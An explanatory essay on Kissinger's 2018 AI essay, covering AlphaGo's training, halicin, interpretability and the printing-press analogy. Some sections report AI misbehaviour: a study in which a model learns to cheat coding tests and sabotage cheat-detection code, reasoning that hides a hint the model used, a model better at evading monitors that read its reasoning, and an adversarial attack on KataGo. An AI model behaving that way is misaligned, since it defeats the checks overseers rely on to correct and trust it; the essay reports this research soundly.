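# Henry Kissinger's 2018 essay "How the Enlightenment Ends" and its argument about AI and human reason

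## What does Kissinger's essay argue, and what led him to write it?

*How the Enlightenment Ends* is an essay on artificial intelligence by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, published in The Atlantic's June 2018 issue. Kissinger (2018) argues that AI could undo the reliance on human reason that the Enlightenment established, because AI systems reach their conclusions by non-human means and cannot explain them.

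Kissinger fled Nazi Germany with his Jewish family in 1938, taught at Harvard, and served Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state. His record in office, especially during the Vietnam War, made him controversial for the rest of his life. When he spoke about the essay at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in February 2019, protesters gathered under a banner that called him a war criminal, according to The Tech's *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019). He was about 95 when the essay came out, and in it he admits that he lacks technical competence. He died in November 2023.

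The Enlightenment, which Kissinger also calls the Age of Reason, was the European movement of the late 17th and 18th centuries that made human reason, rather than tradition or revelation, the test of belief. In 1784 Immanuel Kant, a German philosopher whom Kissinger wrote about as a student, described enlightenment as having the courage to use one's own understanding without another person's direction. Kant's definition is relevant to the essay because Kissinger worries, in part, that people will let machines do their understanding for them.

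The essay grew out of the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Go has far more possible positions than chess, and for decades computers played it badly. That changed with AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, which beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by three games to none (Allen 2017, *Demis Hassabis*).

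### The session he nearly skipped

Kissinger opens the essay by recalling how he came to the subject by chance. Three years earlier, at a conference on transatlantic issues, he nearly skipped a session on AI because it lay outside his usual concerns, but the start of the talk made him stay. The speaker described a program that would soon challenge international champions at Go. The speaker insisted that nobody could have programmed such skill in advance, and that the machine started from the basic rules and improved by playing innumerable games against itself.

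The game led Kissinger to think about history. He wondered what would happen if machines acquired knowledge by processes of their own and applied it to ends for which people may have no category. He asked whether humanity might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture "incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring to them." His comparison focuses on the Incas' bewilderment and leaves out the soldiers and the smallpox.

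He names neither the conference nor the speaker. Later interviews identify the conference as Bilderberg, a private annual meeting of politicians, executives and academics from Europe and North America. The year is in dispute. TIME's 2021 interview, *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade*, places the lecture at the 2016 meeting, and Fortune (2023) repeated TIME's date. Kissinger seems to have remembered the same year. He told his MIT audience that the conference took place in 2016, and he told Newsweek in November 2021 that it had been five years earlier.

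The essay itself points to June 2015, since it was published in the spring of 2018 and says "three years ago". DW's *Ripe for conspiracy theorists?* (2015) reported that the organisers of that year's meeting, in the Austrian resort of Telfs, listed artificial intelligence among the topics. The guest list in Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Liste der Bilderberg-Teilnehmer veröffentlicht* (2015) includes Kissinger, Google's then executive chairman Eric Schmidt, and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. For the 2016 meeting, Bilderberg Meetings (2016) announced "technological innovation" but no item on AI. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol by then, so a speaker in June 2016 is unlikely to have described a program that had yet to challenge a champion. Kissinger's later recollections deserve some weight, but the two agendas and the text he wrote closest to the event make 2015 more likely.

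The speaker may well have been Hassabis, but no participant has confirmed that on record here, and the conference's rules forbid guests to reveal who spoke. Truthdig's *What We Know (and Don't Know) About This Year's Bilderberg Meeting* quotes the Guardian's guess, made from the guest list before the 2015 meeting, that Google's two engineering vice-presidents, one of them from DeepMind, would lead the AI session.

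The essay's version of the story leaves out Schmidt, who is central to later accounts. In December 2021, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*, Kissinger said that he had been trying to avoid the AI lecture when Schmidt stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in. The two men had already been at odds over Google. Schmidt recalled in SCSP's *Episode 1*, a podcast from a Washington think tank that he chairs, that Kissinger visited Google in 2008 and told its staff that the company was a threat to civilisation. Kissinger told TIME that he made the remark because he feared a single private company that could supply the public's information and adjust it to what the public wanted or found plausible, so that "the truth became relative". The essay's passage on the internet uses nearly the same words, so part of its argument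 is older than his interest in AI.

After the lecture, Kissinger writes, he organised informal dialogues with acquaintances in technology and the humanities, and these made him more worried. Kissinger told TIME that Schmidt set up seminars of four or five people every three or four weeks. Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at MIT, joined later, and the three men met every Sunday afternoon for a year to write a book, *The Age of AI* (2021). Kissinger's model for this work was a group of professors from Harvard, MIT and Caltech whom he had watched as a graduate student. They met on Saturday afternoons to ask what could be done about nuclear weapons, and he credited them with the idea of arms control.

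### Why he saw a change of era

Kissinger's 2018 essay on AI was about the end of a historical age, though he later wrote about AI as a weapon and as a contest with China. His student work helps to explain the essay's historical focus. His 1950 undergraduate thesis at Harvard was called "The Meaning of History: Reflections on Spengler, Toynbee and Kant". Oswald Spengler and Arnold Toynbee both wrote large comparative histories in which civilisations rise and decline. According to Losey (2025), in *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, the thesis ran to more than 400 pages and led Harvard to limit the length of later ones. Kissinger himself remembered it as 300 pages.

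When TIME asked why AI mattered to him, Kissinger began with this thesis and said that the meaning and direction of history had occupied his life. He was less interested in the "technological miracle" than in the prospect of "a new period of human consciousness", as different from the present as the Enlightenment was from the Middle Ages. He brings the same habit of mind to the essay, where he looks at a program that plays a board game and asks how it will change the way a whole society explains the world. This habit lets him raise a question that engineers seldom asked in 2018, but it also lets him move from one game to an entire civilisation in very few steps.

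Kissinger had also been thinking about technology for decades. His biographer Niall Ferguson notes in the foreword to Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt's *Genesis* (2025) that Kissinger first became famous for a 1957 book on nuclear weapons. Ferguson also describes a forgotten January 1968 paper for Nelson Rockefeller, then governor of New York, in which Kissinger warned that senior officials were receiving more information than they could handle in a crisis and proposed a computer as the remedy. Once in the White House, he asked for a computer of his own, but the CIA turned him down. Fifty years after the paper, he still feared that officials would be overwhelmed by information, but he had come to see computers as part of the cause.

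### The argument in six steps

Kissinger wrote the essay as a chain of reflections, and he does not number his points. Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Print helped reason to displace faith. The printing press of the 15th century let the search for empirical knowledge take the place of religious doctrine, and the Age of Reason gradually succeeded the Age of Religion. The present world order came out of the thought and action of that age.
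2. The internet already favours information over reflection. People who use it look for facts that meet an immediate need and rarely ask what those facts mean in context. Search engines predict their preferences and tailor the results. Social media distract them from the solitude in which convictions form, and political leaders, under pressure from many small groups, lose the time to think.
3. AI goes further than earlier machines. Automation "deals with means", since it carries out objectives that people prescribe. AI "deals with ends", because "it establishes its own objectives". It also changes constantly as it takes in new data, and Kissinger therefore calls it "inherently unstable".
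4. Three dangers follow. AI may produce results that nobody intended. It may do exactly what people intended and still change how they think and what they value. And it may reach the right conclusion without being able to give its reasons.
5. AI may therefore surpass human explanatory power, which is Kissinger's phrase for the ability of human minds to account for the world in terms that mean something to them. Societies would then live in a world that they could no longer interpret.
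6. Government and thinkers must act. The Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas that a new technology spread, whereas the present age has a dominating technology "in search of a guiding philosophy". AI developers should put his questions to themselves and build the answers into their engineering, and the US government should consider a presidential commission of eminent thinkers.

The weak point in Kissinger's essay is the claim that AI sets its own ends. He gives no argument for it, and his main example is evidence against it. He writes that AI knows only one purpose in Go, which is to win, but AlphaGo's designers chose that purpose. His fears about whether AI's decisions can be explained don't depend on the claim, because a program can reach a goal that people gave it in ways that nobody can follow.

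Kissinger never states in the essay that the Enlightenment will end, though the title implies it. The essay contains more than thirty questions, and he raises nearly all of his gravest ideas this way, including whether humanity will go the way of the Incas, whether small deviations in AI systems could "cascade into catastrophic departures", and whether AI's decisions will go beyond human language and reason. He does make some firm predictions, such as that AI will make mistakes faster than humans do, and larger ones. Critics who refute the forecast that the Enlightenment will end are therefore refuting only the title, and readers convinced of it have answered some of Kissinger's questions themselves.

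### Tay, Go and the driverless car

On unintended results, Kissinger thinks AI is more likely to misread human instructions, because it lacks context, than to turn on its creators as in science fiction. His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 to make friendly conversation in the manner of a 19-year-old girl. It soon made racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Kissinger says that Tay could not define the "friendly" and "reasonable" language its instructors wanted, and he asks what could have helped it define "offensive", since people themselves disagree about what that word means.

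Tay is a weak example of Kissinger's point. It learned from the people who talked to it, and many of them fed it abuse on purpose, so the episode shows careless design in the face of hostile users at least as much as a misread instruction. Kissinger mentions that some technologists called the experiment ill-conceived, but he doesn't pursue the objection. His underlying question is still valid, because people leave most of what they want unsaid, and a system that works only from what they say, or from whatever data reaches it, can go wrong without anyone intending harm.

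Kissinger returns to Go to show how AI might change thought and values even when it works. He writes that before AI, players wanted to win but also hoped to learn strategies that might apply elsewhere in life. AI plays only to win, and by winning with moves that no human had conceived it "has changed both the game's nature and its impact". This argument is missing a step, because a program's single purpose does not alter what a human player hopes to get from Go. That changes only if people start to play like the program or come to value only what it is good at. Kissinger partly recognizes this, since he asks whether humans could learn the new moves "now that they have been demonstrated by a new master". If they could, AI would have enriched the game. He then turns to machines that answer questions about the meaning of life, and asks whether people want children to learn values by talking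 with "untethered algorithms". That brief aside has held up better than the passage on Go, now that more than a billion people have access to chatbots.

Kissinger uses a driverless car to illustrate how AI might reach conclusions it cannot explain. He imagines that circumstances force the car to kill either a grandparent or a child, and asks which it would choose and whether it could say why. If the car could speak, he suggests, it might truthfully answer that it did not know, because it was following mathematical principles and not human ones, or that its questioner would not understand, because it had been trained to act and not to explain. This is a thought experiment, not a description of how actual cars make decisions. At MIT he offered a real case. He had heard that some self-driving cars inch forward at traffic lights, and he asked where they had learned this, since it was "not in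 their instructions". The Tech added in brackets that either engineers program the cars to do so or the cars learn it from data on human drivers, which suggests that engineers may be able to find the cause of behaviour that baffles passengers.

### Two claims that the essay runs together

Kissinger's fear about reason involves two claims, one about machines and one about people, and he moves from one to the other without saying so.

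Kissinger argues that people may be able to use AI's results without being able to understand the reasons for them, a condition usually called opacity. He asks whether AI's decision-making will "surpass the explanatory powers of human language and reason". He also argues that people may stop reasoning because AI's results are so easy to get. Near the end of the essay, he warns that humans could lose the capacity central to their own cognition by imitating a mathematical process as if it were thought, or by "merely accepting the results".

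Either claim could be true without the other. Engineers can explain every step a pocket calculator takes, but people who rely on one may still forget how to do long division. The reverse case came up at the Council on Foreign Relations, where Schmidt described halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers found with the help of AI. Kissinger objected that the researchers knew the drug worked but did not know why. Even if he was right, the researchers had not given up thinking, because they had set the problem and could test the answer.

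The two claims also call for different evidence and different remedies. Researchers have to study the systems to see how much of their workings can be recovered, and study people over years to see whether they are giving up on reasoning. Perfect explanations of a machine's answers would resolve Kissinger's worry about opacity but not his worry about reasoning. They might even make people reason less, since a fluent explanation is easier to accept than a bare answer.

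Only the claim about people fits his title. Enlightenment science accepted some mysteries. Isaac Newton stated the law of gravitation but declined to guess at its cause, though his law was a rule that others could work through for themselves, and AlphaGo offered its opponents no such rule. Kant's definition rules out letting somebody else do one's thinking, and a society could slip into that even if its machines were entirely transparent.

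Kissinger describes AI in two ways that are hard to reconcile. For most of the essay, AI threatens to surpass human reason. Then he writes that the name "artificial intelligence" may be a misnomer, since these machines don't think in any familiar sense but perform "unprecedented memorization and computation". In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019), the philosopher Yuk Hui summarises the essay as a story of machines that can analyse and reason, and that are overtaking human cognition. This is a fair account of the first description, but it omits Kissinger's denial that the machines reason at all.

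The contradiction is sharpest over explanation. Kissinger asks what will happen once AI surpasses humanity's explanatory power, yet his third danger is that AI cannot explain its conclusions. A system that cannot explain anything cannot surpass humans at explaining. The best way to resolve this is probably to read "surpassed" as "outperformed", meaning that machines will produce correct results that humans have not explained. Kissinger came close to saying so in 2021, when he told TIME that with AI "you come up with a conclusion which is correct" and do not know why. This reading makes the essay consistent, but the argument then depends on how people respond. A correct result that nobody can explain does no harm to reason as long as somebody keeps looking for the explanation, and Kissinger offers little evidence on whether people will.

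## Is AI reasoning as opaque and non-human as Kissinger says?

Kissinger bases his account of how AI thinks mostly on two game-playing programs, AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, which he conflates. He is wrong about how AlphaGo learned and mostly wrong that AI sets its own objectives. He also underrates how much people can learn from these programs. His claim that AI cannot explain itself is closest to the truth, although his best-known example is poor.

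### What AlphaGo learned from people

In the essay's opening story, a machine starts from the rules of Go and improves by playing against itself. Kissinger later identifies it as AlphaGo. But AlphaGo began by copying people, as *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes. It used neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. DeepMind built it in four stages.

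1. Imitation. DeepMind took 160,000 games by strong human players on an online Go server, about 29 million positions in all, and trained a network to predict the human's next move. It guessed right 57% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system.
2. Self-play. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. Each win counted as +1 and each loss as −1, and training shifted the weights towards the moves that led to wins. After a day of this, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.
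3. Judging positions. The improved copy played itself again to produce 30 million positions, each from a different game. A second network learned to predict from a position which side would win.
4. Search. During a match, AlphaGo explored a tree of possible continuations. At each branch it followed the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of the continuations it has tried so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability that a network gives to the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that look promising and drifts towards moves that have worked out well.

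The P in that formula came from the network that imitated humans. Silver and colleagues found that this network worked better in the search than the stronger self-play network, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves. So when AlphaGo narrowed down which moves to examine, it relied on a model of human players.

AlphaGo's most famous "inhuman" move, the 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol, astonished the commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) reports that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. AlphaGo could make that estimate only because it had learned from human games.

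DeepMind dropped the human games in a later program, AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started it from random play. A single network looks at a position and outputs move probabilities p and a predicted result v. A search then improves on these first guesses and produces better move probabilities π, and the game ends with an actual result z. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

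(z − v)² − π · log p

The left-hand term shrinks as the network predicts results better, and the right-hand term shrinks as its first guesses move closer to what the search found. A further small term keeps the weights from growing too large. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger version later won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which still used human data. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) records that Master was also the version that beat Ke Jie, so no version of AlphaGo that beat a human champion had learned from the rules alone.

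Near the end of the essay, Kissinger correctly describes AlphaZero, which extended a method developed for Go to chess and the Japanese game shogi, as starting with only the basic rules and no human data. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, so those four hours included a large amount of practice.

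AlphaZero's chess was less alien than Kissinger suggests. It found the 12 most popular human openings by itself and played each of them often during training. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered standard corner sequences before moving on to variations that no professional knew. Kissinger's phrase "unprecedented memorization and computation" doesn't describe how AlphaZero won either. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, and didn't lose any of their 100 games. It was much better at choosing which positions to examine, which Silver and colleagues call arguably a more "human-like" approach.

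### Who chose the goal

Kissinger's claim that AI "establishes its own objectives" is false of these programs. DeepMind scored a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and for chess it added 0 for a draw. It also set AlphaGo to resign when the program's estimated chance of winning fell below 10%. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls winning a "human-defined objective". The programs did form smaller goals, such as capturing a particular piece, but these were means to winning, in Kissinger's own terms, rather than objectives.

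A better argument for his claim is that designers can't put their intentions directly into a system. They write down a score, and training strengthens whatever behavior earns it, which may not be what they wanted. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic showed how far the rewarded behavior can differ from the intended behavior. They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program quit early so that the test software records a pass. They then trained the model on real coding tasks that they knew it could cheat on.

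The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

The researchers had made cheating easy, so the 12% doesn't show how often ordinary models do this. But nobody asked for sabotage, and that is enough to support a weaker version of Kissinger's claim, that AI can acquire objectives its designers didn't choose. He came closer to this version in 2021, when he told TIME that an AI weapon ordered to hit one target might decide that something else met the criteria better. The weaker claim also points to a different remedy. If machines learn bad goals from flawed scoring,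 engineers have to find the flaws and test the trained models, whereas philosophers might have to reason with machines that chose their goals as people do.

### What Go and chess players learned

Kissinger wrote in 2018 that humans had "not yet successfully learned to overcome" AlphaGo's moves, and he asked whether people could learn those moves at all. In ordinary play, machines are still far ahead. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) notes that no human has passed 3,900 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185.

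One exception is KataGo, a free Go program of superhuman strength. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program to find weaknesses in it. That program won more than 97% of its games by exploiting the way KataGo misjudges certain groups of stones that form a ring. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned to set this trap, which human opponents would see coming, and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

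There is good evidence against Kissinger's pessimism about whether people can learn from the machines, which is a separate question from whether they can beat them. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For every move, they had the Go program KataGo choose its own best alternative and estimate the chance of winning after each of the two moves. They scored the quality of the player's move as 100 minus the difference between those estimates in percentage points.

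The scores barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The researchers also identified the move in each game that first departed from every sequence on record. After AI arrived, these novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and familiar moves by about 0.6. Before AI, a novel move was on average about 0.6 points worse than a familiar one, and afterwards it was only about 0.1 points worse. These figures are averages per move, and each player makes 30 moves in that stretch of the game, so small gains add up.

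Players might simply have memorised the computer's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the rest still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, where nearly every game is already in a position without precedent, and found improvement there too.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the computer's line, where a memorised sequence would be no use. These also improved.

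KataGo is an imperfect measure here, because a player who trains with such programs may learn to make the same mistakes. The improvement could also have had other causes. *Computers and chess masters* describes another study by Shin's group, a natural experiment involving Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new software. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This makes it likely that studying with AI caused much of the gain. Lee said after his defeat, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more."

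Kissinger also wrote that AI learns "not conceptually but mathematically". In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for AlphaZero's concepts in its mathematics, which gives reason to think that its learning can be both. They compared the network's internal activity along a line of play that AlphaZero chose (z⁺) with its activity along a line it rejected (z⁻). They then searched for a direction v, using as few components as possible, for which v · z⁺ was at least as large as v · z⁻ at every step. Such a direction may represent the idea behind the plan.

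The researchers eliminated 97.6% of the candidate ideas because they couldn't teach them to a weaker version of AlphaZero by example. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because human games seemed to contain the same ideas.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. All four improved. Together they matched AlphaZero's move on 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and on 24 of 51 afterward. In one position from the study, most players would press an attack on the enemy king, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board.

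The study had four players and no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues themselves call it a proof of concept. The grandmasters' improvement may partly reflect learning to expect strange moves, and they did worse on two of the 13 concepts. The study also partly supports Kissinger's view, because the researchers struggled to put the concepts into words. The grandmasters learned from worked examples without a stated principle, and they could use the ideas before anybody could say exactly what they were.

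### How halicin kills bacteria, and why a model picked it

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Schmidt praised the discovery of the antibiotic halicin. Kissinger objected that its discoverers "didn't know why" it worked and could not have constructed it without AI. The original paper, *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020) by Stokes, Yang and colleagues, contradicts both claims.

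People had already made halicin and investigated it as a possible diabetes drug before the MIT team's model picked it out of a library of about 6,000 known compounds. Schmidt's account, in which one network generated candidates from 100 million compounds and another graded them, is also inaccurate. The team searched a collection of that size afterwards and found other molecules there. Halicin's action was also partly understood. The team's experiments indicated that it disrupts the difference in charge and acidity that bacteria maintain across their cell membrane and draw energy from.

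The team had tested 2,335 molecules against the bacterium *E. coli* and trained a network to predict from a molecule's atoms and bonds whether it would stop the bacteria growing. The network gave halicin a high score but no explanation for it, and the team could not supply one. Kissinger's complaint is fair if he meant the model's choice, but researchers could still study the drug itself through ordinary experiments.

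Researchers can also study such a model's choices. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), Wong, Zheng and colleagues, from the same research group, searched high-scoring molecules for the fragments that accounted for their scores. The fragments led them to a new class of compounds active against drug-resistant staph bacteria. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain, so using a drug before understanding it is hardly the break with the age of reason that Kissinger suggested.

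### When a language model gives its reasons

Unlike Kissinger's imagined driverless car, which could not account for its choice, today's language models readily offer reasons, and the reasons are sometimes wrong.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this text can be trusted. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note giving a supposed answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1.

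These figures understate how informative written reasoning is on hard problems. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation group METR used hints so complicated that models had to work through them in writing. The reasoning then almost always showed that the models had used the hint. Written reasoning may be less informative in newer models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports that in some tests the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

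Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings instead of relying on the model's own account of them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal components estimates the size of the answer while another determines that the last digit must be 5, and the two results combine to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The model had learned that explanation from human writing, but had developed a different method of adding during training.

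This example only partly supports Kissinger. The model could not explain its own method, but researchers could, and the method they found is easy to follow. However, Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts captured only part of what the model was doing. Adding two numbers is also much simpler than making a medical judgement or a military plan. Researchers still cannot take any answer from a large model and recover the full reasons for it. Kissinger's worry about opacity therefore remains largely justified as a description of current research, but not as a claim about the limits of human reason.

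### A machine's proof in human hands

A result from October 2026 is a test of whether people can absorb a discovery that a machine made. It concerns 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in which the task is to decide whether any setting of a group of yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every setting of n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm would need at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases, so no method could do fundamentally better than trying every setting.

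On October 26, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. A computer could check the proof line by line. Anthropic also posted a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

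A computer can certify a proof that no person understands. With only the computer check, mathematicians would have been in the position Kissinger feared, having to take a correct conclusion on trust. The simpler proofs are evidence of understanding, because simplifying a proof usually requires seeing which parts of the argument are essential. The researchers may have had help from AI, so how quickly they simplified the proof is not a measure of human understanding alone, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the result lay beyond human reason.

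Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because a proof consists of reasons, whereas a Go move or a drug candidate comes without any. A proof also leaves out how its author found it, so people can understand why the hypothesis is false without knowing how the machine found the refutation. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version of it, which was refuted at the same time. Researchers now have to find out which of those results they can support in some other way.

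## Does the printing press comparison show that AI could end the age of reason?

Kissinger thought AI marked a change of era largely because he compared it with the printing press, which he considered the invention that most altered modern history. The comparison does not show that AI could end the age of reason. Print did help reason, but slowly, and it also contributed to religious war and witch-hunting. The more serious threat is that people will stop thinking for themselves, and experiments with students are better evidence about that than the history of print.

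### The comparison in 2018 and 2023

Kissinger claims that print "allowed" empirical knowledge to displace religious doctrine. He also claims that print spread philosophical insights that already existed, whereas AI still lacks a philosophy.

These claims are hard to reconcile. If the press allowed the age of reason to develop, then a technology can change how a society thinks, and AI might do so again. But if philosophers had the insights first and the press only spread them, Kissinger needs another reason to think that a machine could undo what philosophers began.

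Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher returned to the comparison in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They argued that print caused a "profusion" of human thought, while generative AI distils what people have already written. Print let scholars repeat and share each other's findings, so Enlightenment knowledge grew step by step, "with each step testable and teachable". AI gives answers whose steps nobody can retrace. In their view, it therefore adds to human knowledge but not to human understanding, and they wondered whether a third way of knowing might emerge, distinct from reason and faith.

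This version is better because it specifies that AI might take away the steps. It also no longer claims that the philosophy came first. In the 2023 version, printing "generated the scientific method" and philosophy "accompanied science". Berkowitz (2023), in *The New Human-Machine World*, took the essay to mean that knowledge would again become unknowable to humans, as it was when it belonged to God. That reading is too strong, since researchers can recover some of the missing steps, as they did with AlphaZero's chess ideas.

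### What the first printers printed

The Gutenberg Bible dates from about 1455. Isaac Newton published his *Principia* about 230 years later, in 1687, and Kant wrote his essay on enlightenment in 1784, about 330 years after the Bible. Kissinger allows for some delay when he says that the Age of Reason "gradually" succeeded the Age of Religion. But the delay is awkward for his claim that only the age of AI has a powerful new technology and no philosophy to guide it, because Europe had the press for two centuries before it had Enlightenment philosophy.

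Early printers mostly sold what readers already wanted. About 45% of the books printed before 1500 were religious and about 77% were in Latin, according to *Febvre and Martin on the Coming of the Book*. In *Book Printing in Europe*, the historian Urs Leu (2017) counts 38 authors or texts that printers issued more than a hundred times each. These make up nearly 30% of the roughly 27,000 editions of the period and include Latin grammars, Cicero, and medieval theologians such as Thomas Aquinas. Most of the authors had died before Gutenberg's invention. Books were also expensive. Leu estimates that a journeyman earned about one guilder a month and that a multivolume printed Bible cost six.

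These counts may exaggerate how conservative the early presses were, because people were more likely to keep Bibles than news-sheets. In *What was printed in the 15th century*, Dondi points out that printers also produced a good deal on current affairs, almost all of it now lost, and that more of the surviving books were by living authors than scholars used to think.

When print unsettled the church, the first result was a different doctrine. Martin Luther heads Leu's list of the most-read authors of the 16th century, and the religious wars that followed the Reformation lasted until 1648. Printers did not have to take sides. Johann Froben of Basel published the classic text of medieval church law in 1494 and some of Luther's earliest works years later, according to the University of Oregon's *Before the Reformation*.

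Print also spread the persecution of witches. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Belief in witches was ancient, but in the 15th century a small circle of theologians and inquisitors developed a theory that witches belonged to a satanic conspiracy. In 1487 one of them, Heinrich Kramer, turned it into a manual for judges, the *Malleus maleficarum*, and printers issued thirteen more editions by 1520. In Central Europe, the odds that a city would hold a trial were about 30% higher when nearly three editions had come out in the previous decade than when only one had. This is a correlation, and trials in nearby towns seem to have mattered more than the book. Still, Kissinger's description of the Enlightenment, as scholars' ideas spread by a new technology, also fits Kramer's manual.

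Printing did not lead to anything like the European Enlightenment in China or Korea, although Chinese printers were using woodblocks by the 9th century and Korean printers were using metal type by 1377. New Savanna's *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023) makes this objection in reply to an interview with Schmidt. Kissinger's 2018 claim that printing "allowed" the Enlightenment is easier to defend, because print may have been necessary for it without being nearly enough to produce it.

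### Did print make knowledge reliable, or did people?

The best scholarly support for Kissinger comes from the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, who argued in her 1979 book *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* that print itself transformed learning. Before print, copyists introduced new errors each time they copied a text, and libraries were scattered or burned. A press produced hundreds of nearly identical copies, so astronomers in different cities could consult the same table, notice the same mistake and correct it in the next edition. Each generation could then build on the last instead of recovering what had been lost. Eisenstein called this stability typographical fixity. Printed lists of errata are one sign of it, since they would be pointless if every copy had different errors.

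Her example was Copernicus. Astronomers had no revolutionary new data until half a century after his death in 1543. But the supply of books had changed in his lifetime, she argued, and with it the data that any reader could obtain and compare.

Eisenstein was more careful than Kissinger about how print changed people's thinking. In *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe*, she writes that the shift to print "revolutionized all forms of learning", but adds that showing that books became more plentiful does not settle how that affected the way people thought. She doubted that historians could ever fully answer that question. Kissinger assumes an answer when he writes that faith gave way to science as the measure of "human consciousness".

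Adrian Johns, a historian of science, replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books weren't especially fixed or trustworthy. Pirates reprinted them carelessly, and authors lost control of their work. In 1712 Newton and Edmond Halley published the astronomer John Flamsteed's observations against his wishes, and Flamsteed later got hold of most of the copies and burned them. In a later book review, Johns (2006) says that the communities that used the press achieved uniformity, and that the machine was only one ingredient. The witch trials fit this view. Cities of the Hanseatic League, an alliance run by merchants, were much less likely to hold trials than other cities, although they also lay farther from where the *Malleus* was published.

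Stallybrass reports that most scholars in the field think Johns finally discredited Eisenstein's thesis, but Johns conceded in 2006 that his side had not yet produced a synthesis to rival hers. The two views are also easier to combine than the dispute suggests, since a press could print five hundred identical copies of a star table, but someone still had to check the table for errors.

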